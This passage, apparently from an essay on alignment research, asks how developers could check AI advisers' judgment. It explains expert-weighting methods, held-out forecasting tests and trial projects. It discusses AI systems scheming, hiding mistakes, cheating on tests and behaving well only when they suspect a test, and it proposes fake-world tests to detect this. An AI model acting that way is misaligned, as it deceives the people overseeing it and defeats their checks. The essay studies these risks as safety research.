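Kitcher describes another way to extend trust, which he calls indirect calibration. Nguyen gives an example of this kind, in which working reactors lead people to trust particle physics. People can see that nuclear engineers succeed, and the engineers depend on the physicists' results. Once people trust the field, they can also rely on its qualifications and its ranking of its own experts.

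A working nuclear reactor is evidence only for the physics its engineers use, such as how neutrons split uranium. It would run just as well if physicists were wrong about dark matter. A checkable success therefore supports a judgment to the extent that the success would have been unlikely if the judgment were wrong.

Suppose someone starts with even odds that a judgment is right. If a project would succeed 90% of the time when the judgment is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, success raises the probability to 90%. By contrast, a year without visible misconduct barely supports the judgment that an AI system is not scheming, because a scheming system would also behave well while people were watching.

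Some checkable results depend on judgments about alignment. For example, Jose and Stastny's explanation of why cheating spreads implies that permission to cheat should prevent the spread. A new experiment could test this prediction, and the result would either support or weaken the explanation.

Another possibility is a contest in which one team secretly trains a model to pursue a hidden aim and another team tries to find it. A team that succeeded repeatedly would probably have learned something about how to find hidden aims. But deliberately planted aims may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

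Containing AI agents also depends on judging what they will try to do. The break-ins of summer 2026 were failures that outsiders could see, somewhat like a reactor accident, and they count against the people who thought those sandboxes were good enough.

The success of chatbots is weaker evidence that their developers can be trusted on uncheckable questions. The developers judged that human feedback would make models more helpful, and hundreds of millions of people can see that it did. That supports their judgment about ordinary requests, but the chatbots would be just as useful if the same developers were completely wrong about how a system much more capable than people would behave.

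By this standard, an AI system that correctly predicted the results of 50 alignment experiments would deserve more trust on alignment than one that had proved 50 famous conjectures, because a proof doesn't depend on judgment about alignment.

### Weighting experts by seed questions

Engineers and risk analysts have a formal way to use such predictions, called the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as a key aid to decisions during the volcanic eruption that began in 1995 on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Analysts have also used it for questions about public health and aviation safety.

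Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a method in which analysts ask each expert the target questions, which are the ones they need answered, and some seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analysts know them or will soon. For every question, an expert gives a median estimate and a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above.

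The analysts then calculate two scores from the seed questions. The accuracy score (also called calibration) is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were correct would do at least this badly by chance. With ten seed questions, about one true value should fall outside such an expert's ranges. The chance of three or more falling outside is 7%, of four or more 1%, and of five or more 0.2%. The full score also uses the medians, and it is lower for an expert whose estimates are nearly always too high or whose ranges are much too wide.

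The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. Without it, an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. Analysts calculate it by comparing the expert's answer with a background distribution, which often spreads the probability evenly over all plausible values. The expert's three numbers divide the scale into four bands, with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If b is the share of the background distribution that falls in a band, the information score is the sum of p × ln(p / b) over the four bands.

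Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions about quantities between 0 and 100. Expert A typically gives a range from 25 to 75 and expert B a range from 40 to 60, both with a median of 50. For A, every band contains 25% of the background, so the information score is 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.25), or 0.37. The same calculation gives 1.15 for B. For simplicity, the accuracy score here depends only on how many true values fall outside the ranges.

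| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values outside the range, out of 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Accuracy score | 0.65 | 0.013 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Accuracy × information | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| Weight | 94% | 6% |

An expert's weight is the product of their accuracy and information scores, divided by the sum of those products for all the experts. B's ranges are much narrower, but B is wrong far too often for that to help. Colson and Cooke note that accuracy scores in real studies differ by several orders of magnitude, while information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, so narrow ranges cannot make up for poor accuracy.

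Now suppose the target question is whether a safety method that works on today's models will also work on the next generation. A puts the chance at 30% and B at 90%. The weighted answer is 0.94 × 30% + 0.06 × 90%, or about 34%, while a plain average would be 60%. The model also gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score is below a minimum, which analysts choose so that the combined answers do as well as possible on the seed questions. If the minimum here were 0.05, the answer would be A's 30%.

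### How well the weights work

Experts need this kind of checking even when they answer questions about their own fields. Across 33 studies conducted from 2006 to early 2015 for clients such as government agencies, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested whether the weights improve the combined answer. When they set the weights and judged the result on the same seed questions, weighting by performance beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. That comparison unfairly favors performance weights, because they were fitted to those questions. So they also set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested the combination on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in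 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result like that would occur about one time in 1,000.

Most of the advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted combination had an accuracy score about 25% lower than equal weighting, but about twice as much information. Whether that is an improvement depends on the decision. Someone planning an evacuation may prefer the narrower forecast, while someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises may prefer equal weights. Cooke also invented the model, and an earlier test by Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. A much larger test of older studies by Eggstaff and colleagues was more favourable, with the true value closer to the performance-weighted median 74% of the time.

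All these tests compare accuracy on some seed questions with accuracy on others, because analysts seldom learn the answers to the target questions. The results show that accuracy on some checkable questions predicts accuracy on others from the same field, but analysts still have to assume that it also predicts accuracy on the target questions.

### Whether seed questions are close enough

Colson and Cooke try to make that assumption safer by insisting that seed questions come from the expert's own field. The population of Venice would be a bad seed question for a volcanologist. Their ideal target is something people could measure in principle but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. Measurements of related things, such as its toxicity in animals, make good starting points. They also pass on Granger Morgan's warning that there may be no expertise at predicting outcomes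 that depend heavily on how people behave.

Some alignment questions fit this description. A developer who wants to know how often the next model will hide its mistakes can ask the adviser to forecast the results of similar experiments on current models. Labs run such experiments anyway, so collecting a few hundred forecasts beforehand would take little extra work. An AI adviser could answer far more seed questions than a human expert, which would make its score much more precise. The developer would have to keep the results out of the AI's training data. It would also have to avoid training the AI to do well on these forecasts, because its score would then no longer be good evidence about its answers to other questions.

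The question of whether competing companies would respect an agreement to slow down is closer to what Morgan warns about. Seed questions are available here too, such as whether a company will publish a promised safety report on time, but they resemble the target question much less.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested how far near-term accuracy helps with long-run questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-run questions) to estimate the chance of various catastrophes. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. By 2025 many of the tournament's shorter-run questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate. More accurate forecasters did not clearly give higher or lower estimates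 of the long-run risk.

This is disappointing, but it doesn't show that seed questions are useless. They can separate two views only if the views imply different answers, and people who disagree about 2100 may expect much the same of the next three years. Analysts who want to use seed questions on AI risk should look for near-term questions on which the two sides disagree. Yudkowsky and Christiano found one about the Mathematical Olympiad, and a few dozen more like it would be more useful than hundreds on which everyone agrees.

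### Hiding what people later learned

Researchers can make an old question uncheckable again for an AI system by leaving the answer out of its training data. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Josh Clymer (2025) suggests holding out everything written after 2020 and testing whether agents make superhuman forecasts about the following years or discover the key results of major research fields. Another version would be to hold out alignment research from 2020 to 2025 and test how much of it the agents can rediscover.

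Clymer responds to the worry that people who don't know how to do alignment research would only train AI systems to repeat their own mistakes. He thinks graders don't need to know the right answers if they can recognise good ways of looking for them, such as changing one's mind when the evidence changes. He would choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, so that they don't just reward answers they agree with. For example, he would ask how student loan policy affects university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal. The held-out years would then show whether the habits the graders rewarded lead to true conclusions.

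Biology before 1961 would be a good place to try this. The training data for a model trained only on text up to 1960 would include Crick's elegant but mistaken argument for a genetic code without punctuation. Researchers could ask the model how likely this scheme is to be right. A model with good judgment would not need to work out the real code, but it should recognize the argument's elegance without being nearly certain of its conclusion. Researchers could then score the model's accuracy over many such questions, as they would a volcanologist's.

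A good result would be strong evidence of ability, because the model could not have copied the answers. But a few later documents in the training data could give the answers away, and so could the wording of a question. For example, asking in 1960 what happens to a cell extract when someone adds RNA containing only the letter U would be a large hint. Researchers also have to count the misses because, as with the InnoCentive contests, a few hits among many attempts would not make the agent a good adviser.

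Developers also want to consult a different model from the one tested. Text from before 2020 contains much less about AI, so a model trained on it would know less about alignment than a current system. Good results would support the training method, but developers would still have to assume that the method worked equally well on the current system.

Clymer accepts that the test cannot show whether an agent reports its conclusions honestly. An agent might know more than anyone about the effects of a minimum wage and still tell politicians what they want to hear. His proposal therefore assumes the agents are not badly misaligned to begin with. A commenter on his post argues that an agent could tell original research from work that people know how to grade, unless developers restricted its knowledge so severely that it became useless for many kinds of research.

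In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests a cheaper version that needs no retraining. MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which both study risks from AI, have unpublished conceptual work, and a developer could test whether a system reproduces or improves on it. But nobody has checked that work either, so a match would show that the system thinks like those researchers, including any mistakes they made.

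### Old arguments that experiments have tested

Carlsmith's example of deceptive alignment suggests a test even closer to the target. Researchers would collect claims about alignment that people could once only argue about, hide the later results from a model, and ask it how likely each claim is. One claim might be that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests will misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers could score people the same way if those people had written down their views before the experiments.

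These claims are probably the best seed questions. They come from the right field, and people argued about them the way they now argue about safety plans. Someone who judged them well would have shown almost exactly the skill developers need.

Few suitable checkable questions exist. If researchers found 30 yes-or-no questions, an adviser answering at random would get 20 or more right about 5% of the time. With ten such advisers, the chance that at least one would do that well is about 40%, so a developer who tested many systems and chose the best could easily choose a lucky one.

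The answers can also be unclear, as when two teams disagreed about whether giving a model permission to cheat stops misbehaviour from spreading. An experiment may settle less than it seems to, because researchers often have to induce the behaviour they want to study, for instance by telling a model how to cheat. This shows that the behaviour can happen, but a safety plan usually depends on how often it will happen when no one induces it. The claims that became testable first were probably the more concrete ones, so good judgment about them may not extend to vaguer questions, such as how much risk a developer should accept to stay ahead of a reckless competitor.

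### Trial projects

Greenblatt wants developers to watch AI systems do long pieces of real work before relying on them. They could give a system a project in alignment research, or one in a field that people understand better, such as string theory. For a field that is now well developed, they could remove its accumulated knowledge from the training data, start the system from the field's early, confused state, and see whether it makes sensible progress. He expects comparisons with other fields to allow the most thorough testing, though they would take a lot of work to set up.

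Judging the results of these projects is a much bigger problem than their length. Suppose that after a handover a system would work for months at 50 times human speed. A trial run a fifth as long would cover several years of human work, so developers would have to extrapolate only by a factor of five. But in a field full of messy conceptual arguments, people could take months or years to review that much work.

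A good result in string theory would show that the system can stay sensible over a long project, which no set of short questions can show. But string theory doesn't involve deciding whether to trust a government or when to stop building stronger systems. Greenblatt thinks such strategic decisions are harder to test with historical examples, and suggests that people could keep making them for a while after AI systems had taken over other work.

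He also suggests testing a system on forecasting without training it to forecast. The developers would give it a lot of computing power and ask for the most accurate predictions it could make. A system that was trying might train a copy of itself on past events, check how well the copy did, and combine several methods. The developers would then compare the forecasts with what happened. This tests whether a system uses all its abilities on a task it hasn't been rewarded for, and a poor result is useful to know about whether it comes from a lack of skill or a lack of effort. The test stops working if developers start training on it.

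### Moving the limit of what people can check

The sharp-eyed observers were useful to Galileo because they could check things that other people couldn't. Developers can create the same situation by training a system with weaker checks than they have available, then using the stronger checks to see how it behaves. Greenblatt proposes varying the quality of the checks and the length of the tasks. Ideally, he would get a curve that predicts behaviour on tasks too hard to check from behaviour on easier ones, but he expects the results to be messier.

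Suppose researchers train three copies of a model. They reward the first only for work that people can check within a minute, the second for work that people can check within an hour, and the third for work that people can check within a day. They then examine each copy's reports on all three kinds of task. The table gives invented figures for the share of reports that are accurate and complete.

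| Longest check used in training | Tasks that take a minute to check | Tasks that take an hour | Tasks that take a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minute | 97% | 72% | 55% |
| An hour | 97% | 96% | 74% |
| A day | 97% | 96% | 95% |

The first two copies each became much less reliable just beyond the limit of their own training, falling from 97% to 72% and from 96% to 74%. The copy in the bottom row passes every test, but its reliability will probably also fall on tasks that take longer than a day to check, where nobody has tested it. A developer who looked only at that copy would probably trust it even on tasks that take a month to check. If the top row had instead read 97%, 95% and 94%, the developer would have a good reason to expect reliability to carry over, much as Galileo's contemporaries did.

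This design comes closest to giving the positive reason Magnus asks for, because it tests directly whether reliability continues past the point where training stopped. It also helps separate the effect of difficulty from the system's conduct. Tasks that take longer to check are usually harder to do, so any system may do worse on them. But the third copy's 95% shows that a model of this kind can do the day-long tasks well, so most of the first copy's shortfall must come from its training. That training may have taught it to be careless when nobody checked its work, or just left it without practice.

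Even a flat curve covers only tasks that people can check, including those that take a month, and the questions that matter most lie well beyond it. No amount of time would let people check today whether a plan will work on a system that doesn't exist. Developers could also overfit by trying one training method after another until the curve looked flat. As a remedy, Greenblatt proposes developing a method against one set of tests, judging it with a very different set, and preferring methods that developers have some independent reason to expect to work.

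A system that knows it is in a test can defeat any of these designs, because it can behave well wherever it thinks people might look. Greenblatt therefore assumes that developers have ruled out scheming by other means before they rely on behavioural tests. A less hostile system could cause a similar problem by learning to do well on whatever tests people can build. He suggests misleading such a system about which tests exist, if necessary by building a whole fake world around it, and checking whether its behaviour changes. That would take a lot of resources, and the fake world would have to fool a system that may be better than the developers at spotting mistakes.
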